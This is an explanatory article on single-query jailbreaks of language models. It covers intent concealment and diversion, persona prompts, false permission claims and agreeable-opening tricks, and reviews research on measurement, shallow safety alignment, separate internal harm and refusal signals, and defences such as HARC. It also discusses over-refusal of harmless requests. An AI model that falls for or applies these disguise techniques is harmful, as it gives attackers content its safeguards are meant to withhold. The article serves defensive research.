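# Single-query jailbreaks that hide or divert harmful intent: why they work, how they are measured and how they are stopped

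## What a single-query black-box jailbreak is

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to give an answer its safeguards should prevent. In a single-query black-box jailbreak, the attacker cannot see the model's internals and gets that answer in one response to one prompt.

Single-query jailbreaks tend to rely on disguise. In concealment, the attacker presents a harmful request so that its purpose is not apparent. In diversion, the attacker gives the model another task or focus so that the harmful part gets less scrutiny. As a harmless example, suppose a developer has trained a model never to reveal the ending of a certain detective novel. The model refuses when a reader asks for the ending outright. The reader might have more success by asking a question that does not seem to be about the ending (concealment), or by requesting a larger piece of work in which the ending is a detail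 (diversion).

### How a chat model comes to refuse

A chat model begins as a program that continues text. In pre-training, developers expose it to billions or trillions of examples, and an algorithm adjusts its weights (the strengths of the connections inside it) to reduce its mistakes. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model has broad knowledge but has not yet learned to answer questions consistently or to refuse them.

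The habits come from post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the base model further on chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate the model's outputs, and training makes the highly rated kinds more likely. Safety training uses the same methods for a narrower purpose. For the detective novel, the developer would supply example responses that keep the ending secret, and raters would give low ratings to every response that revealed it.

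This training makes the model likely to refuse requests like those that drew refusals in training, but it doesn't give the model a list of forbidden answers to check against. The model's behaviour on requests that look different is much less certain. The training also doesn't reliably erase what the model learned in pre-training. Researchers have tried to make models "unlearn" dangerous subjects, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes this as hard to do robustly so far.

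Developers therefore also use adversarial training, in which they construct attacks, including jailbreaks, and train the model to handle them properly. Nearly all leading models get some adversarial training. Developers need specific examples of a failure before they can train against it, so this defense necessarily lags behind new attacks. But examples are not scarce, since one crowd-sourcing effort collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models.

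The product built around a model has its own safeguards. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han, 2026) sorts defences into six stages, starting with training. When a prompt arrives, a guard model (a separate model that screens text and can block it) may stop it, or another step may alter it to neutralise a harmful intent. Some methods intervene in the model's computation while it writes. Afterwards, another model can revise the draft, and a guard model can check the prompt and answer together and block the exchange. The US standards agency NIST (2025) points out that guard models may fail on the same inputs as the model they monitor. Safeguards can also refuse harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones, which researchers call over-refusal.

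Providers can also act on the user's account instead of the text. NIST lists logging user activity, banning users whose intentions appear malicious, checking identities and capping the number of queries. These measures also burden honest users, and enforcement can catch legitimate safety researchers. Some forms of misuse are hard to spot in any log.

### The attacker and what the attacker can see

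In NIST's taxonomy, a jailbreak is a direct attack, in which the system's own user tries to get round its restrictions. Indirect prompt injection is easily confused with this, but there a third party plants instructions in material that the model will read on someone else's behalf, such as a web page or an email, and the victim is often the user. For example, a job applicant might hide a line of white text in a résumé telling the recruiter's screening software to rate it highly. This can work because a language model takes in instructions and data through the same channel.

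Jailbreaks and prompt injections use overlapping techniques, and a planted text can itself contain a jailbreak. The defender's options differ because a system can treat a retrieved document as untrusted and ignore any instructions in it, but it can't ignore the user's prompt, which the product is meant to act on.

In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the text that comes back. A white-box attacker also has the model's weights and can calculate which changes to a prompt would push the output in the desired direction. *DoubtProbe* (2026), a paper on a jailbreak defence, assumes that a black-box attacker on a system with safeguards can submit any text and see the final outcome, but not the weights, the model's internal signals or the workings of the safety classifier. An attacker who gets a refusal may therefore not know whether it came from the model or from a guard model.

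The term "black-box" does not specify how many times the attacker may try. The black-box attacker in the survey *SoK* (2026) can read refusals, adapt the prompt repeatedly, and practice on a substitute model. This attacker is far more likely to succeed than one who gets a single attempt, even though both have the same view of the target.

### From shared personas to disguises

People wrote the early public jailbreaks by hand and passed them around. Many asked the model to play a character to whom the usual restrictions did not apply. These prompts work much less well on newer models. Luo and Han tried three persona prompts on 100 harmful requests, with five attempts at each. On Vicuna, an older open model, the personas succeeded on 95 to 100 requests, compared with 58 for the same requests in plain words. On GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, the personas succeeded on none or one, while the plain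 requests succeeded on seven and five respectively. The personas probably did worse than plain requests because developers had trained later models against them.

Automated search for jailbreak prompts appeared in 2023. Some methods used an open model's weights to optimise prompts, then tried them on closed models. Others used one language model to write prompts against another and revise them based on the replies. These iterative attacks need many responses. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) allowed up to 100 responses per request, and six of the seven attacks driven by a language model used 40 or more on average.

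Some later work looks for disguises that should succeed on the first query, avoiding the expense of repeated queries. *Exploring Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs through Intent Concealment and Diversion* (Cui, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports high success on several models with a single query, although its stated threat model allows an attacker to refine prompts over a limited number of queries.

Actual attackers may use much cruder methods. In August 2026 the security group Cisco Talos published an analysis of prompt logs recovered from attackers' own machines. According to *AI Guardrails Don't Need to Be Hacked, Just Asked Nicely*, a blog post by the consultancy Convective, Talos found no sophisticated encoding, and mostly the attackers claimed to have permission and the model complied. A false claim of permission is about the simplest way to hide harmful intent, and it requires no knowledge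 of jailbreak research. The logs came from people who failed to protect their own machines, though, so they probably under-represent careful attackers.

### Single-turn and single-query

A single-query attack sends the model one prompt in total. A single-turn attack also uses one prompt per attempt, with no earlier exchanges to lead the model towards the forbidden answer, but the attacker can try again in a new conversation with the same prompt or a better one.

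He and colleagues count attempts in target calls. A target call is one response generated by the target model, the model under attack, so asking for ten responses to a prompt in one batch counts as ten calls. In their tests, each call carries only the current prompt, so every attack is single-turn. An attack can still be iterative, because it may use earlier replies to write its next prompt and may continue for 100 calls.

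Retrying helps an attacker even when the prompt stays the same. Chat models normally choose their words with some randomness, so a model may refuse a prompt once and answer it on another try. If a disguise gives an attacker with a single query a 5% chance of success, 20 independent attempts give a 64% chance of at least one success, and 100 give more than 99%.

Papers often blur the distinction between single-turn and single-query attacks. Luo and Han describe single-turn attacks as ones that "succeed in a single query", but they give them a budget of 5 to 80 queries per request, depending on the attack. The attacks that work by disguise, the nearest in their study to concealment and diversion, get 36. Luo and Han disclose these budgets and use them to compare attacks on equal terms, but a reader who combines their definition with the results table will greatly overestimate what one prompt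 can do.

The number in such tables is nearly always the attack success rate, or ASR: the share of tested harmful requests for which the attack succeeded. In symbols,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D} I(Q_d)$$

where $D$ is the set of requests, $|D|$ is how many there are, $Q_d$ is the attack's attempt at request $d$, and $I$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. If the set holds 100 requests and the attack succeeds on 30, the ASR is 30%. The value of $I$ comes from a judge, which may be a keyword rule, a trained classifier or another language model that reads the response and decides whether it counts. Judges make mistakes in both directions, and an ASR is only as good as the judge behind it.

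With 100 requests, a common size for these test sets, the sampling error on that 30% is about nine percentage points either way, so an attack that scores 35% on the same set may be no better.

Retries make the formula ambiguous. Suppose each of the 100 requests gets five attempts, and the judge marks 45 of the 500 responses as successful, spread over 30 requests. The attack has succeeded on 9% of responses and 30% of requests, and an author could report either figure as the ASR. The 30% is the success rate with five attempts per request. If those attempts were plain repeats, the 9% estimates the success rate with one. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) recommends that authors state whether they count responses or requests, and report a single-attempt baseline next to any result that allowed more.

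### What is at stake for defenders

A reported jailbreak can have large consequences. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and the company complied by disabling both for every customer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, the government's letter gave no specifics, but the company understood that officials believed they had learned of a way to jailbreak the models.

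The number of queries matters to defenders because several of their safeguards depend on repetition. He and colleagues point out that an attacker who keeps querying a commercial model runs into rate limits, may trigger abuse detection, and may get a warning or lose the account. An attacker who needs 40 attempts for one answer also leaves a string of refusals and near-identical prompts in the log, while a single-query attack leaves one exchange designed to look like ordinary use. By the time anyone reviews that exchange, the attacker already has the answer. The provider can still ban the user and repair the weakness, but prevention has to come from safeguards that work on one exchange at a time, namely the model's own training and the guard models that check its input and output.

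The provider may have no record of the attacker's preparation. The definition of a single-query attack limits only calls to the target, the model under attack, and not work done elsewhere. An attacker can have another model draft the prompt, or test it on a private machine running an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), where no provider can see the attempts. How much this saves the attacker depends on whether a prompt that works on one model also works on another, which is an empirical question.

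The advantage also shrinks when the attacker needs more than one answer. Someone who wants help with a long project has to send many prompts, and if they all hide the intent in the same way, they leave a pattern in the log that account-level monitoring can find.

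## How hiding a purpose differs from distracting a model

Before there is any answer to check, a guard model may block a harmful prompt on arrival, or the target model may refuse it. Hiding the prompt's purpose mainly tests how well the guard interprets the prompt, while distracting the target model mainly tests that model's judgement as it works.

The earlier example of a model that must keep a detective novel's ending secret shows the difference. One reader asks which characters could return in a sequel. This is a question about who survives, but it never mentions the ending, so a guard that looks for questions about the ending will let it through. Another reader asks for a table of all forty characters with their ages, jobs and last appearances. This request hides little, since anyone who reads it carefully can see that the last column gives the plot away. But with forty rows to fill,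 the target model may fill in that column like any other.

A guard model doesn't have to fill in the table, so the extra work doesn't burden it in the same way, but a long prompt can still make harm harder for it to detect. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents a guard model that checks each prompt separately, reports that long and sophisticated narratives seemed to dilute the signs of harm in some of the prompts the guard missed. A well-hidden purpose can also get past the target model as easily as past the guard. Hiding and distracting therefore differ in which weakness a prompt mostly relies on, and many attacks rely on both.

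### Separating the two effects

Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding in Plain Text*, a paper on detecting disguised jailbreaks, treat every prompt as a goal plus a framing. They borrow the idea from research on human decisions, where people react differently to "90% survival" and "10% mortality" although the facts are the same. In their account, a model complies when

$$\omega(F)^{\mathsf{T}}(r_T - b_T) > U$$

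where $T$ is the task that the goal calls for, $r_T$ and $b_T$ list its rewards and penalties, $\omega(F)$ is the weight that the framing $F$ puts on each consideration, and $U$ is a threshold the model has learned. A new framing leaves the rewards and penalties alone but shifts the weights, which can push the total over the threshold. Diversion fits the same formula if extra work lowers the weight on the penalties. But the formula is an assumption that motivates their detector, and they did not measure these weights in a model.

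Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026), in *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, come closer to separating the two effects by experiment. They gave 15 models the same 100 harmful requests in two forms, one that stated the aim outright and one that left the model to infer it from the rest of the prompt. They also varied the amount of unrelated text around the request, up to 64,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The table shows the average share of responses that did not fulfil the harmful aim.

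| | No unrelated text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim stated outright | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Aim left to inference | 55% | 43% | 42% |

Hiding the aim alone lowered the rate of safe responses by 45 percentage points, and adding the longest unrelated text alone lowered it by 5. Doing both lowered it by 58, more than the sum of the two. Safe response rates varied a lot between models. When the aim was hidden and no unrelated text was added, GPT-5.2 responded safely to 76% to 92% of requests, depending on how much inference the requests required, and Gemini 2.5 Flash to only 7% to 9%.

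This probably understates the effect of diversion, because a model can ignore unrelated text but has to work on a diverting task. Fu and colleagues also varied how much reasoning the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b did before answering. With hidden aims and the longest text, the share of its responses that were safe rose from 12% at low effort to 63% at high effort. In the written reasoning of a smaller model from the same family, failures to notice the harm fell from 73% of responses to 13%. The researchers suggest that working out what a request means and judging whether it is harmful may compete for the same limited reasoning. If so, a demanding task could weaken a model's judgement even when the harmful part is stated openly, though the evidence from the written reasoning is only a correlation.

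### Why purpose is hard to read from text

A locksmith's apprentice and a burglar can ask the same question about how a lock fails, so the wording alone doesn't reveal the purpose. *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) includes a user study of seven requests with this ambiguity. For the five about gaslighting, fraud, theft, identity theft and cyber attacks, 13% to 35% of answers leaned towards refusing, and 28% to 42% were neutral or unsure. For the two about pornography and bomb making, 73% and 66% leaned towards refusing. People may have been reacting to the topic more than to any sign of purpose.

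When the text does contain clues to the purpose, they can take many forms. Kwon (2026) tested this with harmless messages in *They Infer What You Meant*. Each message ended with the same words about a finished project, such as a birdhouse, and an earlier clause showed whether the sender wanted praise or criticism. A classifier that used only which words appeared was right 48% of the time on phrasings it had not seen, no better than chance. A safety filter that has learned the vocabulary of old disguises could fail on a new one for the same reason. The models' internal signals did distinguish the two purposes, but one small model still gave unwanted feedback to about a third of the senders who wanted praise.

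People also disagree about hard cases. Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026), in *Paved with True Intents*, asked annotators to infer the user's intent from the prompt alone and judge whether the prompt was harmful. When several annotators labelled the same prompt, their agreement on harm was 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on ordinary prompts is presumably higher, because the researchers picked prompts that confused an automated classifier. But the source dataset marked 70% of the selected prompts as adversarial, so they are a fair sample of what a guard faces under attack. The new labels matched the dataset's original ones on only 72% of prompts. A guard model trained on labels like these will be least reliable on disguised requests.

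One response is to treat intent as a matter of degree. OpenAI's grading instructions in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) have three levels: definitely benign, definitely malicious, and a middle level for requests that may look benign but could serve a malicious end. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) tests whether models adjust their help accordingly, using benign, ambiguous and malicious versions of the same task. On the ambiguous versions, small changes in wording often changed what the models did. This makes concealment easier, because an attacker may only need to make a clearly malicious request look ambiguous rather than innocent.

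### Harm that the prompt never states

In *When Humans Leave Context Unsaid*, Chen, Zi and colleagues (2026) distinguish explicit from implicit risk. A prompt carries explicit risk when its words signal the harm, as in a request to make a bomb. It carries implicit risk when the harm depends on background that the reader must supply. Their example is advice to brush one's teeth with laundry detergent, in which no single word is alarming. They argue that safety training tends to pair a prompt directly with a refusal, so a model learns to recognize alarming words but not to infer the harm in a prompt that lacks them.

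To test this, they used scenarios that implied a prejudice without hostile language, then drew the prejudice out over two turns. The scenarios came from three test sets, covering social stereotypes, implicit hate speech and discriminatory computer code. The targets were four recent models: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen3.6-27B. Averaged over the 12 combinations of model and test set, the two versions of the attack succeeded 78% and 67% of the time, compared with 23% and 18% for two established multi-turn attacks. The stronger version succeeded on 85% to 100% of the stereotype scenarios, 66% to 90% of the hate speech scenarios and 52% to 70% of the code requests.

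More reasoning helped only a little here. With Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, the attack success rate fell from 95% to 80% on stereotypes, from 88% to 82% on hate speech and from 70% to 65% on code. This gain was much smaller than gpt-oss-120b's, perhaps because a model can reason at length without treating implied prejudice as something to refuse.

The attack takes two turns, so its success rates are weak evidence about single-query jailbreaks. The study's closest comparison is a direct request in one prompt, which used the same scenarios and succeeded 23% of the time on average. Its success rate ranged from 2% for GPT-6.1 Sol on code to 86% for Gemini 3.6 Flash on stereotypes.

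The criterion for success was also fairly loose. Another language model judged whether a response contained stereotypical, hateful or discriminatory content, so a response that spelled out someone else's prejudice could count. Human annotators who reviewed 100 of the cases agreed with the model's verdicts at least 96% of the time, which supports the judge's consistency but doesn't make the criterion stricter. Chen and colleagues limited the study to social harms, and they expect existing safety training to do better on subjects where the wording reveals more of the harmful intent. Their results are good evidence that current models miss unstated social meaning, but much weaker evidence about dangerous technical instructions.

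### An attack that combines the two

The phrase "intent concealment and diversion" comes from Cui and colleagues, whose attack uses both and, they say, needs only a single query. They tested it on AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, with GPT-4o as the judge, and report success rates from 63% on Llama 2 to 98% on GPT-3.5. The best rival attack in their comparison could use up to 20 queries per request and had lower success rates on all five models, between 51% and 90%.

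They also claim that the attack carries over well between models. They sent identical prompts to every model, and the success rate never fell below 63%, while two of the rival attacks scored above 40% on one model and zero on another. This shows that the attack works on a range of models, which is slightly different from transfer in the strict sense, because the attack does not tune its prompts to one model before trying them on the next.

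Cui and colleagues attribute the success to the model's weak multi-step reasoning, which the extra work overloads. But their headline figures measure concealment and diversion together, so they don't show how much each contributes.

The same paper introduces BiSceneEval, a test set in two parts. Most earlier sets contained only questions, which mainly test whether a system blocks harmful requests. BiSceneEval has 319 harmful questions and adds 433 toxic passages for the model to reproduce, which test whether a system catches harmful output. The researchers also removed near-duplicates, having found that 24 of the roughly 500 AdvBench requests asked for bomb-making instructions. Such repetition can cause a single weakness in a model to be counted many times. On the questions, human graders found success rates from 47% on Llama 3.1 to 88% on GPT-3.5. On the passages, an automatic comparison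 with the original text gave rates of 39% to 77%.

Cui and colleagues tested 11 models from an earlier generation, released between November 2022 and July 2024. None was a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and they say the attack's effect on such models is an open question. If overload is the right explanation, better reasoning should weaken the attack, and the gpt-oss-120b result suggests that it does.

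For defence, they recommend combining fixed protection, which comes from carefully prepared training data and safety training, with live analysis that breaks each incoming prompt into parts to identify the combined request. They did not test this design, and they acknowledge that the live analysis would need extra computing and regular updates.

### The attacker's dilemma

The better an attacker hides a purpose from a model, the more likely the model is to answer a different question, because the model being misled also has to produce the answer. Suppose an office assistant helps with everything except planning surprise parties, and an organiser wants to get thirty colleagues into Sam's flat before Sam comes home at six. The assistant refuses a plain request. Asked for help with "a dinner at Sam's", it gives a plan, but the first step is to send Sam an invitation. Asked how to move thirty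 people through a narrow hallway, it gives sound advice on crowd flow but doesn't mention keeping quiet or turning off the lights.

Diversion also has a drawback. If the party is one item in a request for the whole office calendar for December, the assistant may well include it, but probably as a single line giving a time and place.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Real is Your Jailbreak?*, ran five attacks on four older models and had people grade the answers. When one attack buried the request in a demanding technical task, GPT-4o mini answered without any stock refusal phrase on 91% of requests, but the graders counted only 5% as successes. Another attack tended to change the request itself, so that a question about stealing sensitive information became one about ordinary theft. Many other answers stayed on the subject but were too thin to use. Tian and Tandon (2026), in *Intent-Hiding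 Jailbreaks*, similarly found that responses from several small models fulfilled less of the harmful request, on average, as the prompt gained more harmless material. Incomplete answers were a problem even in the text-copying half of BiSceneEval, where 93% of the attack's failures on GPT-3.5 occurred because the model did not reproduce the whole passage.

The dilemma offers protection when a useful answer depends on the purpose of the request, as the timing of the party depends on Sam not knowing about it. It offers little for a question like how to fit thirty chairs into a small flat. The answer is the same for a surprise party and a book club, so the organiser can ask plainly and lose nothing. Similarly, the false claims of permission in the Cisco Talos logs misstate the reason for a request but leave the request itself clear. For ambiguous requests, *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests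 with Indistinguishable Intent* points to bounded explanations, which answer the question but leave out the details that would make it directly useful for harm. A system can give these without deciding who is asking or why.

The dilemma also weakens as models improve. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) found that more capable models lose less of their accuracy under a jailbreak. A more capable assistant might infer from a few hints that thirty people need to be silent by six o'clock and plan accordingly, but it could then also recognise the surprise party and refuse.

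## Why a model can recognise harm and still answer

A model can recognise a harmful request and still answer it, because recognition and refusal are separate steps. Experiments on models' internal signals suggest that a jailbreak can prevent refusal without preventing recognition. In these experiments, recognition means only that a model's internal state differs measurably between harmful and harmless requests.

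### Two explanations from 2023

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) gave two explanations for why safety training fails. They called the first competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to continue text, follow instructions and be safe, and a prompt can set these aims against each other. For example, a model must reveal the ending of the detective novel to fully obey the request for a table of its characters.

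Their other explanation is mismatched generalisation. Pre-training covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand requests in forms that it never learned to refuse. A model trained only on plain English examples to keep the novel's ending secret might still reveal it when asked in Welsh verse.

Diversion and concealment correspond only loosely to competing objectives and mismatched generalisation, respectively. For example, Wei and colleagues classify distracting extra requests, a form of diversion, as mismatched generalisation because safety training rarely includes them.

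The researchers tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, then among the most advanced models. Attacks built on the two principles succeeded on more than 96% of the harmful prompts, including all 32 in a set drawn from the developers' own safety tests. The researchers also changed one part of an attack at a time to see which parts mattered. One attack told the model to open its reply agreeably, and it stopped working on GPT-4 when they substituted a neutral greeting. Another set rules that excluded the usual ways of refusing, and its success rate fell to zero when they reversed the rules. The success rates are generous because any answer on the forbidden topic counted, however poor.

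Wei and colleagues argued that making models larger would not solve the problem, because the conflict between objectives comes from what training rewards, and a more capable model has more abilities that safety training can miss. Developers have since blocked particular attacks, including the old persona prompts, but the success of the implied-prejudice attacks suggests that safety training still lags behind what models can understand.

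In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for competing objectives inside two small models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. They studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one part of a text to another, during a jailbreak that exploits a model's tendency to continue text. They labelled heads "safety heads" if disabling them made the jailbreak succeed more often, and "continuation heads" if disabling them made it succeed less often.

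Deng and colleagues then amplified the heads. In Llama-2-7B, multiplying the output of three safety heads by five cut the attack success rate on AdvBench from 16% to 4%, while doing the same to three continuation heads raised it to 64%. Changing a few components can therefore make the jailbreak more or less likely to succeed, as we would expect if the model has competing objectives. However, they chose the heads for their effect on this one jailbreak, which depends on placing text outside the normal boundary of the user's turn. The same heads may matter less when an attacker can only disguise a request.

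### Safety training that stops after a few words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a reply, which they call shallow safety alignment. They compared how base models and their safety-trained versions predicted each token of the same harmful answers. The predictions differed most at the start and much less further on.

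A small piece of probability shows why this can look like safety. The chance that a model gives a harmful answer $h$ to a request $x$ is

$$P(h \mid x) = P(h_1 \mid x) \times P(h_{>1} \mid x, h_1)$$

where $h_1$ is the first token of the answer and $h_{>1}$ is the rest. Suppose safety training cuts the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9. The harmful answer then has a probability of 0.0009, and the model passes its safety tests. But if something in the prompt makes the first token certain, the probability jumps to 0.9.

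Qi and colleagues used 330 harmful requests to test how the opening of a reply affects the rest. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 69% of them, but only 2% when the researchers made its replies begin with a stock refusal phrase. The safety-trained version resisted almost every plain request, but it produced harmful content 42% of the time when they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57% when they supplied the first forty.

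A model can recognise harm and still answer partly because training gives it little practice in stopping once it has begun a harmful response. People who write example responses don't begin a harmful answer and then break off to refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces the later harmful text that would be penalised. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) derives a similar result mathematically. Under its assumptions, the training signal for later tokens stays small through repeated updates, so the model's predictions for those tokens remain close to the base model's.

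A black-box attacker usually can't write the start of the model's reply, but a request can make some openings more natural than others. A table of forty characters begins with column headings, which leave little room for a refusal, and the model may write many rows before it reaches the ending. Shallow alignment also helps explain why repeating a prompt can work. Qi and colleagues point out that random word choice will sometimes produce an opening that isn't a refusal, and the rest of the answer may follow.

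Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, investigated why starting a model's reply with an agreeable opening is so effective. Such an opening cut the refusal rate of the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B on harmful requests from 100% to 3%. Kwon then blocked attention from the early part of the reply to the opening. In a base model, this reduced the share of harmful continuations from 64% to 25%, while blocking an equal amount of attention elsewhere left it at 64%. A base model has not been trained to refuse, so most of the opening's effect probably comes from the model's ordinary tendency to continue text. This supports the pre-training part of the competing-objectives explanation.

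If alignment is shallow, training on later tokens should help. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B further on 256 examples in which a reply starts harmfully and then turns into a refusal. When the first five tokens of a harmful reply were supplied, the attack success rate fell from 42% to 3%. For an attack that optimises prompts using the model's weights, the rate fell from 66% to 19% on AdvBench. The model lost little of its general helpfulness. But the tests did not include attacks that disguise a request, and a model can recover from a bad start only if something in the text still prompts it to refuse.

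*ShallowDefend* (2026) instead trains the model to write an assessment and a decision before it answers. This spreads the effect of training across the assessment rather than concentrating it in the opening words of a refusal.

### What a direction in a model is

Shallow alignment explains how a refusal can fail once an answer has begun. To find out whether the model had detected the harm, researchers look at its activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token and updates layer by layer. Each list may hold thousands of numbers.

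If each list had only two numbers, every prompt would be a point on a graph. Suppose requests for the novel's ending average (5, 2) and other questions about the novel average (1, 2). The arrow from the second average to the first is (4, 0), which points straight right. That arrow is the direction for "asks about the ending". A new prompt at (4, 6) is far to the right, so it resembles a request for the ending, whatever its second number means.

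With thousands of numbers the calculation is the same:

$$v = \frac{\mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}}{\lVert \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}} \rVert}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{harmful}}$ and $\mu_{\text{harmless}}$ are the average activations for the two kinds of prompt, and dividing by the length of their difference makes $v$ one unit long. Researchers can measure how far a prompt's activations lie along $v$. They can also add $v$ to the activations or remove it, a technique called steering, to see whether the model's behaviour changes. They compare two directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 when the directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles. When the similarity is 0, a prompt's activations can move a long way along one direction without moving along the other.

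*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) identified a direction that controls refusal in a range of open chat models. Removing it stops a model from refusing harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. The paper left open whether the direction represents refusal itself or something like harm or danger. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) later found distinct directions for 11 categories of refusal, rather than a single one, although steering with any of them led to much the same trade-off between refusing too little and too much.

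### Separate signals for harm and refusal

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* that models represent harmfulness and refusal as different directions in their activations. They studied versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 at the last token of the user's request and at the last token before the reply, after the markers that close the user's turn.

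The informative cases were harmful requests that the models accepted and harmless ones that they refused. At the end of the request, the activations for accepted harmful requests resembled those for other harmful requests, but just before the reply they resembled those for accepted harmless requests. The first position therefore seems to reflect whether the request is harmful, and the second whether the model will refuse. Zhao and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between the two directions in Llama 2 was only about 0.1.

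Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction can make a model refuse a harmless request, so Zhao and colleagues needed a test to separate them. They asked the models whether a request could cause harm, with an affirmative word meaning "harmful" and "no" meaning "harmless". Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless request changed the answer to "harmful". This is good evidence that the direction concerns harm, because a simple push towards refusing would have favoured "no". Adding the refusal direction generally left the answer at "no". Zhao and colleagues take this to mean that the model's judgement had not changed, but a push towards refusing words would produce "no" whether or not it had.

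In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) tracked harm and refusal signals from the request to the start of the reply in four open models with 7 to 14 billion weights. They wrapped openly harmful requests in role play, which cut refusal rates from 41–99% to 0–10%, depending on the model and test set. For comparison, they wrote a harmless version of each request that kept its topic and form. In the jailbreaks they examined, the refusal signal was low overall, but the harm signal stayed high for some.

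They then measured how much of the usual difference between harmful and harmless requests remained during the role play, where 1 means about all of it and 0 means none. The results below are for the later layers of three of the models on AdvBench.

| | Over the request | Just before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Role play overturned the refusal | 0.75–0.80 | 0.09–0.14 |
| Model still refused | not given here | 0.26–0.30 |

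The difference was still clear where the models read the request, but it had mostly faded where the reply began. When the researchers restored it there, the models refused again, in some settings 100% of the time. That figure is optimistic because the researchers tested the correction on the same requests they had derived it from. Related edits also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 34 percentage points in Llama and 87 in Gemma. The edited signal evidently carries information about harm, but it also makes the models more likely to refuse in general.

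### Whether the signal is really about harm

A measurement that separates two sets of prompts may be detecting their style. *False Sense of Security* (2025) tested classifiers that detect harmful requests from a model's activations. Their accuracy exceeded 98% on prompts like those they were trained on, but fell by 15 to 99 percentage points on prompts from other sources. Kwon's detector had a similar weakness. On a scale from 0 to 1, it gave harmful AdvBench requests an average score of 0.97, but unsafe requests phrased differently only 0.49. Harmless requests that sounded dangerous scored 0.21, so the detector was responding to more than alarming words.

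The main finding has support beyond such classifiers. Chowdhury and colleagues matched the topic and form of their requests, and Zhao and colleagues changed a model's stated judgement by steering. It seems safe to conclude that some information about harm survives some jailbreaks, but it is harder to say how much, because the measured amount depends on which examples define the direction.

### HARC as a test of the explanation

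In *HARC* (Harmfulness-And-Refusal Coupling), Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the separation between the two signals to build a defence. They first located each signal's direction in Llama-3.1-8B, using 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts. The directions were most alike around layer 12 and furthest apart in the late layers, from 20 to 28.

Three kinds of successful jailbreak affected the model's harm and refusal signals differently at layer 27. A persona attack left the harm signal high but suppressed the refusal signal. An attack that rewords requests in more innocent terms suppressed the harm signal but activated the refusal signal. An attack that presents requests as computer code suppressed both. Over the first 32 tokens of the reply, both signals were strong again for the persona and rewording attacks, and moderate for the code attack. The model was therefore registering harm in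 its answer after it had started to reply.

A strong signal along the refusal direction doesn't guarantee a refusal. Under the rewording attack, the model answered even though this signal was active, which a simple account doesn't easily explain. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the persona and rewording attacks each left both signals at moderate to high levels.

If the gap between the signals lets jailbreaks through, closing it should make them fail. For each harmful training prompt, Chua and colleagues applied the penalty

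$$L = \max(0,\ m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\ m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

where $p_{\text{harm}}$ and $p_{\text{ref}}$ are the cosine similarities between the model's activations and the two directions, and $m$ is a target of 0.5. If the harm signal is 0.6 and the refusal signal is 0.1, the penalty is 0.4, and training raises the refusal signal to reduce it. For harmless prompts, the penalty applies when either signal rises above zero. The researchers applied the same penalties to the first 32 tokens of the reply. They also trained the model on ordinary refusals and discouraged changes to its harmless answers.

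The ordinary training could reduce jailbreaks without any coupling, so the effect of coupling is best measured against a control model that received the same training without the coupling penalties. The table gives averages over the rewording attack, the code attack and a persuasion attack.

| Model | Measure | Original | Control | HARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Harm score under attack | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
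| Llama-3.1-8B | Harmless requests refused | 10.9% | 6.5% | 3.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Harm score under attack | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Harmless requests refused | 9.1% | 9.6% | 2.6% |

The paper calls the harm score an attack success rate, but it is the average of a judge's ratings from 1 to 5, rescaled to a range of 0 to 1. A score of 0.12 therefore doesn't mean 12% of attacks succeeded.

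Coupling reduced harmful answers. It accounted for about 30% of the improvement on Llama and half of it on Qwen, and ordinary training accounted for the rest. General ability hardly changed, and refusals of the harmless requests in this test fell. Another defence, RepBend, had a lower harm score on Qwen, but it refused every harmless request in two test sets.

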